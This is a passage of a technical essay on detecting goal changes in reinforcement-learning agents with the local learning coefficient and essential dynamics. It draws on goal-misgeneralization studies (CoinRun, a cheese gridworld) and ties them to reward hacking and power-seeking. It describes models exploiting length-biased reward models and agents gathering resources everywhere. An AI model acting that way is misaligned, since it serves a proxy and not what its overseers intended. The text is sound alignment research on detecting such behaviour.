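Disagreements between the two measurements would therefore be informative. If the output curve moves to a new plateau and the LLC estimate stays level, the agent may have adopted a new route or a new goal that is equally complex. If the LLC estimate changes while the outputs stay the same, the network may have reorganized internally, or its policy may have changed in states missing from the probe list. In the gridworld, the list can include every state, so the only remaining explanations would be internal reorganization or an error in the LLC estimate.

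## Changes of goal that the return does not show

The gridworld agent seeks the top-left corner in phase 2b and the cheese in phase 3, but it earns the same return in both phases when the cheese is always in that corner. The returns differ only in the 71% of arrangements where no shortest path to the corner passes the cheese. The difference in return between the two phases therefore depends on α, the share of training episodes that place the cheese at random.

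| α | Gap in expected return between phases 2b and 3 | Episodes per 1,000 in which phase 2b misses the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 425 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps assume γ = 0.98 and episodes long enough to reach the cheese. Elliott and colleagues trained agents with α between 0.4 and 0.7, where the switch is obvious. At α = 0.01, ordinary variation between batches of a few hundred episodes could easily hide the switch, even though the agent would behave differently in most arrangements after it.

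### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A researcher can tell a new goal from a new route by putting the agent where the candidate goals require different moves. Suppose the cheese is two cells to the right of the mouse. A corner-seeking agent goes up or left with probability 49% each, and right or down with probability 1% each. A cheese-seeking agent goes right with probability 97%, and in each other direction with probability 1%. A single move to the left then multiplies the odds that the agent is seeking the corner by 49. When the cheese is in the corner, both agents go up or left with the same probabilities, so a thousand episodes would not change the odds.

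*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. Its test first compares two explanations of the agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is following an arbitrary rule. This comparison is needed because an agent that does badly in a new situation may not be pursuing any reward. If pursuing a reward explains the path better and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, the paper calls this goal misgeneralization. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate reward.

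Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

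Success rates in such tests need a chance baseline, because an agent can run into the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and a standard trained agent only 3.63 percentage points more often. The study suggests that this small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, so the trained agent's 59% success rate may not show that it was even partly pursuing the coin.

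The test also compares only the goals that somebody has thought of. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to conclude that it had learned to move right instead.

It is similarly unclear whether the gridworld agent in phase 2b seeks the corner or only moves up and left, because in an open grid, moving up and left always leads to the corner. One test would be to add a wall that forces a detour to the right. An agent seeking the corner should go around it, while one that only moves up and left would get stuck. But training included no such walls, so getting stuck might just mean that the agent hadn't learned to go around them.

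A rare intermediate phase suggests that the goal can also change one part at a time. In this phase, which Elliott and colleagues call 2c, the agent takes a shortest path to the cheese unless the cheese lies on one particular side, for example to the right. It collects the cheese in 54% of arrangements, compared with 29% in phase 2b and 100% in phase 3. This favours interpreting phase 2b as unfinished cheese-seeking, at least in the runs that pass through phase 2c. The other runs are compatible with a real switch of goal.

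### How rare conflicts let a wrong goal survive

In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger from one agent to the next. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

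In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied the maze version of the cheese environment. They use the term "proxy goal" for an unintended goal that mostly rewards the same behaviour as the intended one. They proved that if returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in at most a fraction ε of training situations, then some policy pursues the proxy goal everywhere and still comes within ε of the best training return. This is because the policy can lose at most 1 in each conflict. In the gridworld with α = 0.01, the fraction of situations with a conflict is about 0.007, and the actual loss in return is 0.006.

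The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that they do not model which nearly optimal policies training tends to find.

Their proposed remedy is minimax regret, which judges a policy by the situations where it does worst. An adversary keeps choosing situations with high regret, so it moves the cheese away from the corner as long as the agent ignores the cheese. A policy within ε of the best possible worst case has an expected regret of at most ε under any mix of the situations available to the adversary. This guarantee assumes that the designers can train in the rare situations and that the reward is correct there. In gridworld experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find minimax policies, and some of their agents still pursued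 the proxy.

### Looking for the switch with the cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC could reveal the new goal using only situations where the goal doesn't affect the return. They took checkpoints of agents trained on a mixture of cheese positions, but estimated the LLC with the cheese always in the corner. Phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret in that setting, and principal components of the policy's outputs there would show at most a change of route.

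Estimates made in mid-training can be too low because the sampler finds parameters with lower regret near the checkpoint. This setting largely avoids that problem because, on corner states, a checkpoint from either plateau already has close to the lowest possible regret.

Elliott and colleagues found that the transition to phase 3 was "frequently visible" as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope. However, the estimates varied much more than those made on the full training mixture, both within phases and between runs. They think better sampler settings might help but did not pursue this.

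They do not give the share of transitions that produced a spike, or the number of spikes without a transition. The second number matters at least as much. Suppose one in ten stretches of training contains a transition, and 80% of transitions produce a spike. If 20% of the other stretches also contain a spike, only 31% of spikes mark a transition, but if 2% of the other stretches do, 82% of spikes mark a transition.

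A spike is also weaker evidence than a lasting rise, which would suggest that the cheese-seeking network reaches the corner in a more complex way than the corner-seeking one did. A spike shows only that something happened between the two stages. The agent may have briefly become worse at reaching the corner while it learned to go elsewhere, in which case the return on corner states would also have dropped. Elliott and colleagues plotted the corner-only regret beside the estimates, so readers can check individual runs for this.

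The January 2026 version of their paper makes stronger claims. Its abstract says that the LLC detects phase transitions on states where the policies have identical regret, and presents this as a sign that the LLC captures changes in the underlying algorithm. Later versions leave the experiment out of the conclusion and describe it in an appendix, with the word "frequently" and the warning about variance. The later wording fits the evidence much better.

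The theory does not require the LLC on corner states to change when the goal does. For example, an agent might have two parameters, the strength u of a habit of going up and left and the strength v of a tendency to approach the cheese. Either is enough when the cheese is in the corner, so the regret there could be (u + v − 1)². Training could then change the goal completely, from u = 1, v = 0 to u = 0, v = 1, along a line where the regret is always zero and the LLC is always 1/2. The LLC could change only if the switch also changed how sensitively the behaviour on corner states depends on the parameters. That may well happen in a real network, where the same weights affect many situations, but it has to be shown by experiment.

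### False alarms and misses

A change in the LLC estimate can be a false alarm. For example, the gridworld agent's estimate fell late in training while its policy barely changed. Counting only rapid rises would exclude this decline, but it would also exclude the transformer stages in which Hoogland and colleagues saw the estimate fall.

Even a rapid rise in the estimate that reflects a real change of policy may not indicate a change of goal. The average estimate rises by about 96 between phases 1 and 2b, when the goal arguably stays the same, and by about 203 between phases 2b and 3. With some settings the agent goes directly from phase 1 to phase 3. An investigator who saw a single rise in an unfamiliar run would not know which of these three changes had occurred.

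The level of the estimate is not enough to tell phase 2b from phase 3 either. Across 25 runs, the estimate averaged 126 in phase 2b (standard deviation 46) and 328 in phase 3 (standard deviation 85), so an estimate of 200 is about one and a half standard deviations from each average.

The LLC can miss a change of goal when the old and new goals are equally complex, like the two corners of the symmetrical grid. It can also miss a new goal that affects so few situations that its contribution to the LLC is smaller than the sampling noise. Gradual changes may be missed too. If an agent learned to approach the cheese in one column after another, the estimate might climb steadily without a plateau on either side, and a procedure that detects plateaus or sudden rises would not register the change.

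Essential dynamics can instead mistake a new route for a new goal, or miss a change confined to situations outside its list.

Neither method identifies the goal. The LLC is a single number, and a principal component is a list of changes in action probabilities that someone still has to interpret. An investigator can use a boundary to choose which checkpoints to compare, but has to compare them in situations where the candidate goals conflict. If there are no candidates, the investigator can start with the situations where the two checkpoints behave most differently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary automates a similar search, but it looks for high regret and so requires the intended reward.

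The answer may also depend on which part of the agent one examines. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted its return. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned a different proxy, assigning high value to a location. PCA on the actor's outputs would not reveal a change in what the critic values until that change affected the agent's moves.

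### Whether simplicity explains the wrong goal

Elliott and colleagues' main theorem extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the loss and episodes in place of examples. They use it to argue that training may settle on an unintended policy because it is simpler. They cite Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues (2025) for the argument. Let δλ be the amount by which the intended policy's LLC is higher, and δG the amount by which its regret is lower. A Bayesian learner prefers the unintended policy when

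δλ > (n/log n) · δG

To apply this to alignment, they let δG be the largest regret that is still safe, and call any policy with more regret "misaligned". They assume that the available computing power determines n. A misaligned policy can be preferred if it is simpler by enough to satisfy the inequality.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A Bayesian learner trades regret against the LLC in this way | Proved for large n under the theorem's assumptions, leaving out smaller terms |
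| A misaligned policy is one with too much regret | A definition |
| Gradient descent makes the same tradeoff, with n set by computing power | An analogy |
| The unintended policy has a lower LLC | Supported by estimates for the gridworld at α = 0.6, not established with the cheese always in the corner |
| The same thing happens in reward models | Untested |

The definition is weakest in the cases that matter most here. At α = 0.01, the corner-seeking policy has a regret of only 0.006, so it would count as aligned with a tolerance of 0.01. When the cheese is always in the corner, as in Langosco and colleagues' maze, δG is zero, so there is no tradeoff and the Bayesian learner prefers the policy with the lower LLC.

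But that LLC must be the one for the training distribution, in which the cheese is always in the corner. Only estimates made with the cheese in the corner are therefore relevant, and they vary too much to show that the corner-seeking policy is simpler. The clear difference between phases 2b and 3 comes from estimates that include other cheese positions.

The gridworld allows a rough check of the analogy with gradient descent. At α = 0.6, δλ is estimated at about 203 and δG is about 0.37, so the critical sample size, at which a Bayesian learner would switch goals, is about 4,600 episodes. The agent was still seeking the corner after 2,000 gradient steps, each using a batch of episodes. If each batch held at least three episodes, the agent had already trained on more than 4,600, so something other than the tradeoff would have been making it seek the corner.

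This check is not decisive. Elliott and colleagues' sampler used strong localization, which may make the estimated δλ much too small. A value ten times higher would raise the critical size to about 60,000. The critical size also depends on the units of reward. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, the critical size would fall to about 310, although the optimal policies and their LLCs would not change. In reinforcement learning the experimenter chooses the scale of the loss, whereas in ordinary Bayesian statistics the probability of the data fixes it.

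Comparing runs with the same reward avoids the problem of units, and the evidence from such runs goes against the analogy. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of gradient steps before the switch from phase 1 to phase 2b. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delayed the switch by about 200 steps. But a higher α also increases the regret gap between these two phases, because an agent that goes up or left at random often walks past randomly placed cheese. If the LLCs stay the same, the inequality therefore implies an earlier switch. This counts against using computing power to decide which policy training will have reached, though it doesn't refute the weaker hypothesis that each transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart at some n.

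A simpler explanation for why the agent first learns to seek the corner is that it gets far more practice at reaching it, whatever the complexity of the policy. At α = 0.6, the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of episodes and in each other cell in about 0.5%. Elliott and colleagues note that Langosco and colleagues mainly suggest a bias towards simplicity as the cause of goal misgeneralization. But Langosco and colleagues also say that a proxy may be easier to learn because it gives rewards more often. An experiment could separate the effects of frequency and simplicity by making the corner the rarer location, or by making two equally frequent goals differ in complexity.

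Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to score answers. If "longer answers are better" fits the preference data nearly as well as a more complex account of quality, the free energy formula favours the simpler rule. Training the language model on that reward would amplify the bias towards longer answers.

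A reward model learns from labelled examples, so Watanabe's original formula covers the first half of this argument, but only for a Bayesian learner. The second half differs from the gridworld case. In the gridworld the reward is right and the policy is wrong, whereas a language model that pads its answers may be optimal for the reward it was given and so have no regret. Testing the argument would require LLC estimates for reward models that rely on length and for others that don't, which Elliott and colleagues do not report. They also describe an even more speculative case, in which an agent trained in many environments learns to gather resources in all of them because that is simpler to represent than a separate policy for each.

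## Applying the methods to other agents

The gridworld makes the LLC unusually easy to estimate. Moves are deterministic, a program can calculate the best possible return, a GPU can simulate thousands of episodes a second, and the training distribution never changes. Elliott and colleagues also used the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, and removed the part of the network that predicts returns. Few other agents meet all these conditions. Essential dynamics requires only a checkpoint's outputs on a fixed list of inputs, so most of the difficulties in applying the methods to other agents concern the LLC.

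### Unknown optimum and random transitions

Not knowing the optimal return is no obstacle. Regret is R_max − R(w), and the LLC estimate uses only the difference in regret between the sampled parameters and the checkpoint w*:

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[R_max − R(w)] − [R_max − R(w*)] ) = nβ · ( R(w*) − E[R(w)] )

R_max cancels out of the estimate, and it also drops out of the sampler's gradient because it is a constant. For example, if nβ is 1,000, the checkpoint's return is 0.60 and the samples' average return is 0.47, the estimate is 1,000 × (0.60 − 0.47) = 130 for any value of R_max.

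Both averages have to be precise, however, because nβ multiplies any error in them. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) measured the returns of trained agents, and of agents with slightly altered parameters, in 27 standard environments. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the standard error after 200,000 steps was typically 0.67% of the mean return. In the Atari game Breakout, it was about 22%. If rewards are scaled so that the mean return is 1, and nβ is 1,000, these errors amount to about 7 and 218 units of LLC. The Breakout error is larger than the gap of about 203 units between the gridworld's corner-seeking and cheese-seeking phases. Reducing it to 10 units would take about 95 million steps for the checkpoint's own return alone.

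Random transitions are a bigger problem for the theory than for estimating the LLC. Elliott and colleagues' main theorem assumes that no possible episode returns more than the best expected return from its starting situation, but a lucky episode can violate this assumption. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a coin flip for 1 or 0. Both choices have the same expected reward, so both have zero regret. Over 10,000 coin flips, luck typically shifts the total reward by about 50, while an extra unit of LLC adds only about 9 (log 10,000) to the free energy. The effect of luck grows with √n, where n is the number of episodes, but the complexity term grows only with log n, so luck can outweigh a difference in complexity. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond their assumption will require new techniques.

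The LLC is still well defined in a random environment because it depends on expected regret, which averages over the randomness. One can therefore still estimate it, but the theorem no longer links the estimate to what a Bayesian learner would prefer.

Language models that learn to answer single questions satisfy the theorem's condition on transitions. Each action adds a token to the text, so the current text and the chosen token determine the next state, and a program that checks the final answer always gives the same answer the same reward. A model that searches the web or talks to people doesn't satisfy the condition, because its transitions are random. The theorem also requires that the network can represent an optimal policy, which here means one that answers every training question correctly.

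### Replayed episodes

Many agents learn partly from stored episodes that earlier versions of their policy produced. Elliott and colleagues' theory accounts for this by weighting each episode by the probability of its actions under the policy being evaluated, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the investigator needs only the stored action probabilities.

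The weights can vary enormously. If the new policy gives every action in a 64-step episode 10% more probability than the old one did, the weight is 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446. With 10% less, it is about 0.001. A few episodes can then dominate the average. The weights also fail if the old policy never took an action that the new one takes. Elliott and colleagues instead ran new episodes at every step of the sampler, because this usually gives less noise. That is easy in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

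### Algorithms with other objectives

REINFORCE follows the gradient of the expected return, so it directly reduces regret. Other algorithms optimize other objectives, so the investigator has to decide which function the LLC should describe. The points below about other algorithms, curricula and self-play are inferences from the definition of the LLC, not experimental results.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can usefully move on each batch of episodes. It estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average, and raises the average of

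min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A )

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, "clip" keeps ρ within the given range, and c is often 0.2. Suppose an action is as good as the alternatives, but noisy estimates put its advantage at +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Making it 30% more likely leaves the expected return unchanged, but this action's contribution to the objective is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.3 = −0.05. An LLC based on PPO's objective would therefore count some harmless changes as harmful. PPO also resets the old policy after every batch, so each checkpoint would have a different objective.

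Estimating the LLC of the regret makes more sense, whichever algorithm trained the agent. Parameters that affect only a value network then add nothing to the LLC, and shared layers contribute through their effect on the policy. If the training loss also included a term that rewarded randomness in the policy or kept it close to a reference model, the checkpoint may not be near a minimum of the regret. Adding that term to the sampler's loss should help.

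A value network can have its own LLC, based on its prediction error over a fixed set of episodes. Measuring it could be worthwhile for an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose critic learned a different proxy from its actor.

If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, its return changes only in jumps, when two values cross, so the sampler has no useful gradient to follow. Converting the values into probabilities would provide a gradient, but it would also slightly change the policy being measured.

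### Curricula and self-play

In a curriculum, the training situations change as the agent improves, which can change the LLC even if the agent stays the same. Suppose parameter u controls behaviour in easy mazes and parameter v in hard ones. While training includes only easy mazes, the regret is u² and the LLC is 1/2, because v does not affect the regret. Once hard mazes are added, the regret becomes u² + v² and the LLC at the same point, u = v = 0, rises to 1.

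The remedy is to use one fixed mixture of situations for every checkpoint. Elliott and colleagues point out that this is reasonable in the gridworld because the optimal policies and intermediate phases are the same for every α and γ strictly between 0 and 1. A fixed mixture may not suit a curriculum as well. An agent trained only on easy mazes is probably far from any minimum on a mixture that includes hard ones, so its LLC estimate would be too low. Estimating the LLC on both the old and the new mixture at each change of curriculum would at least show how much of a jump in the estimate comes from the change of mixture.

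Self-play is harder because the return depends on the opponent as well as the agent. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent playing an exact copy of itself has an expected return of zero at every checkpoint, however much it improves. Freezing the copy while the sampler changes the agent gives a usable function, but the resulting LLC can be misleading. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every policy has the same expected return against an opponent that plays each move with probability one third. The regret is then zero for every policy and the LLC is 0, so perfect play would appear to be as simple as a policy can be.

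A fixed pool of varied opponents avoids this, but a checkpoint may again be far from a minimum against the pool. Essential dynamics has neither problem if the list of positions stays fixed.

### Whether other agents learn in stages

Sullivan and colleagues provide indirect evidence about whether stages are common. For each of their 27 environments, they took a PPO agent, usually from the last tenth of training, and plotted its return as they moved its parameters along two random directions. Simple control tasks mostly had broad peaks. Atari games with rare rewards often had large flat or very noisy regions. In Freeway, flat regions at several heights surrounded one smooth peak. In Private Eye, a large region of zero return separated the agent from a much higher peak.

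An agent in a flat region could go a long time without improving and then improve suddenly, but such a plateau need not involve a tradeoff between regret and complexity. An agent that has not yet found any reward has nothing to learn from, and the length of the plateau depends on how it explores. If the return is zero throughout its neighbourhood, its LLC estimate is also zero. The plots also show the area around one checkpoint, along directions that training almost certainly did not take.

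Sullivan and colleagues then measured returns along the direction of the policy gradient at checkpoints throughout training. In almost every environment they occasionally found "cliffs", where the return stays level or rises for a short distance and then falls sharply. To test whether cliffs affect training, they resumed it for 2,048 steps from 12 checkpoints with a cliff and 12 without. With A2C, an older policy-gradient algorithm, returns fell in all eight settings when training resumed from the cliff checkpoints. In one setting, returns fell by 7.0% from the cliff checkpoints and rose by 4.4% from the others.

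PPO's returns changed by at most 0.4% at both kinds of checkpoint. Sullivan and colleagues take this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs, but PPO may have changed the policy too little to reach them. Either way, sudden changes in an agent's training can be collapses, and a method based on the assumption that regret falls and the LLC rises at every transition would misclassify them.

Evidence for developmental stages in larger agents is mixed. AlphaZero learned many chess concepts in a burst, but the language models in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* mostly changed along nearly straight lines. Elliott and colleagues suggest applying the LLC to language models trained with reinforcement learning, but they have estimated it only in the gridworld.

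Flat regions can also distort an LLC estimate. An agent's return cannot fall below the worst possible value, whereas a language model's prediction loss can grow without limit. If the sampler moves far enough from the checkpoint to ruin the policy, the return stops changing and the estimate approaches nβ times the checkpoint's return, regardless of the shape of the minimum. Elliott and colleagues chose their settings partly to avoid this.

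Even so, their samples performed noticeably worse than the checkpoint. The average estimate for the cheese-seeking phase was about 328 with nβ at 1,000, so the sampled policies earned 0.33 less than the checkpoint on average. The corner-seeking policy from the previous phase earns about 0.37 less than the cheese-seeking one, so the typical sample was nearly as bad. In an environment with narrow peaks, the same settings could easily move the sampler off the peak altogether.

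### The cost of an estimate

For each gridworld checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues ran 5 chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels (starting arrangements of mouse and cheese) per step. That makes 144 million episodes if each chain used its own 4,800 levels. The reported running time supports this reading. One chain took about an hour. With 64-move episodes, that would be roughly 510,000 moves a second, close to the 450,000 they report for training on an older GPU.

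| | Training run | LLC estimate for one checkpoint | Outputs of one checkpoint on every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 78 million | 144 million | none |
| Moves or states evaluated | 5 billion | up to 9.2 billion | 14,520 |
| GPU time | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | well under a second |

(The number of episodes in training assumes one per 64-move rollout.)

One LLC estimate takes longer than training the agent. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each of three phases across 25 runs. If every run had all three phases, the estimates would take about 2,250 GPU-hours, compared with 75 for training the runs.

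The compute or time required rises with the length of an episode. If a language model needed one GPU-second to produce and score an answer, 144 million answers would take 40,000 GPU-hours per checkpoint. A robot that needed a minute per attempt would take 274 years to make as many attempts. Smaller batches and shorter chains would take less compute or time but make the estimates noisier. Reinforcement learning is already noisy enough that Elliott and colleagues used five chains instead of the usual four.

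In a very small environment, the sampler could calculate the return exactly instead of running episodes. For the gridworld, this requires evaluating the policy in 14,520 states, about a twentieth of the number of moves in one sampler step.

In a larger model, the main constraint on essential dynamics is storage. Recording a language model's outputs at 1,000 positions with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens produces about 50 million numbers per checkpoint. Like essential dynamics, Honarvar's modes of parameter movement need no sampling, but they require the full parameters of every checkpoint and at least one derivative calculation per mode at each checkpoint. For 51 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, the parameters alone total about 3.6 billion numbers.

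### Comparing a policy with its own checkpoint

A cheaper kind of LLC leaves out the reward. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a "behavioral loss", which is the average squared difference between a network's outputs and those of its own checkpoint:

L_B(w) = average over inputs x of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖²

This method was developed for interpreting networks in general. For an agent, the inputs could be a fixed list of states and the outputs its action probabilities. With the gridworld's sampler settings and 4,800 states per step instead of 4,800 episodes, the number of network evaluations would fall by a factor of up to 64, and no simulation would be necessary. The checkpoint is also always at an exact minimum, because no other parameters can match its outputs better than its own, and this removes the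 problem of estimating the LLC in mid-training.

However, a behavioral LLC measures how tightly the parameters must be set to reproduce one particular policy, rather than to perform equally well. If two moves are equally good, changing the balance between them leaves the regret at zero but increases the behavioral loss. A parameter that controls only this balance adds nothing to the regret's LLC but typically adds 1/2 to the behavioral LLC. Most of the gridworld's arrangements have two equally good moves, so the difference could be large. The free energy tradeoff also disappears, because the behavioral loss is zero at every checkpoint, good or bad.

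The behavioral LLC can be lower than the ordinary one, although Bushnaq and colleagues state that it is always at least as high because matching every output is stricter than matching the average loss. Suppose an agent makes the wrong move with probability w² and the checkpoint is at w = 0. The regret is proportional to w², so the ordinary LLC is 1/2. The squared difference in probabilities is proportional to w⁴, so the behavioral LLC is 1/4. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, may suit language models better. It also works better here, because the divergence from the checkpoint's policy is approximately w², which makes the behavioral LLC 1/2 as well.

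With KL divergence, an agent that merely grew more confident would appear to become simpler. For a policy with two possible actions and a parameter equal to the difference between their logits, with nβ at 1,000 and a localization strength of 200, the estimate is about 0.28 when each action has probability 0.5 but only 0.0025 when one has probability 0.999. The true LLC is 1/2 in both cases. Regret also becomes less sensitive to the logits as a policy grows more certain, which might contribute to the late decline in the gridworld estimates. Elliott and colleagues attribute that decline to simpler representations of the same policy.

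Bushnaq and colleagues also propose measuring the LLC at a fixed tolerance, so that networks whose outputs differ only by noise count as the same. They suggest that one could base the tolerance on the variation between training runs with different seeds. Choosing it this way would be risky for agents, because separate runs can end with very different but equally good policies, as AlphaZero's did in the Ruy Lopez.

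### Single layers, susceptibilities and patterning

Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating refined LLCs for an agent's separate layers. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) developed refined LLCs in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Sampling one layer at a time doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed, because the whole agent still has to act at every sampler step. Estimating refined LLCs for all 18 layers of the gridworld network with the same settings would take about 90 GPU-hours per checkpoint.

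*Susceptibilities*, which Baker and colleagues introduced for small language models in 2025, measure how the LLC of a component responds to a slight change in the training data. Elliott and colleagues suggest varying an agent's reward or starting situations instead. In the gridworld, the natural choice is α, the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese. Let O(w) be any quantity of interest, such as how often the agent reaches the cheese. For the distribution that the sampler draws from,

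d E[O] / dα = −nβ · Cov( O, G_uniform − G_corner )

where G_uniform and G_corner are the regrets with the cheese placed at random and in the corner. If sampled policies that do relatively well with random placement also tend to have a high O, then increasing α raises the average of O. An investigator could calculate this from the samples for an ordinary LLC estimate, after measuring both regrets for each one.

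In 2026, Wang and Murfet proposed *patterning*, which uses susceptibilities in reverse to choose changes to the training data that should encourage a desired behaviour. For an agent, this could mean automatically changing the mix of starting situations, much as the adversary in minimax regret training does. Elliott and colleagues report no experiments with single-layer LLCs, susceptibilities or patterning in agents.

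A susceptibility describes the effect of a very small change on policies near one checkpoint. The switch from the corner to the cheese is a large change in policy, and a sampler tied to a corner-seeking checkpoint may never reach a cheese-seeking policy. The susceptibilities it estimates might therefore be a poor guide to how much earlier the switch would happen if the cheese's position varied more.
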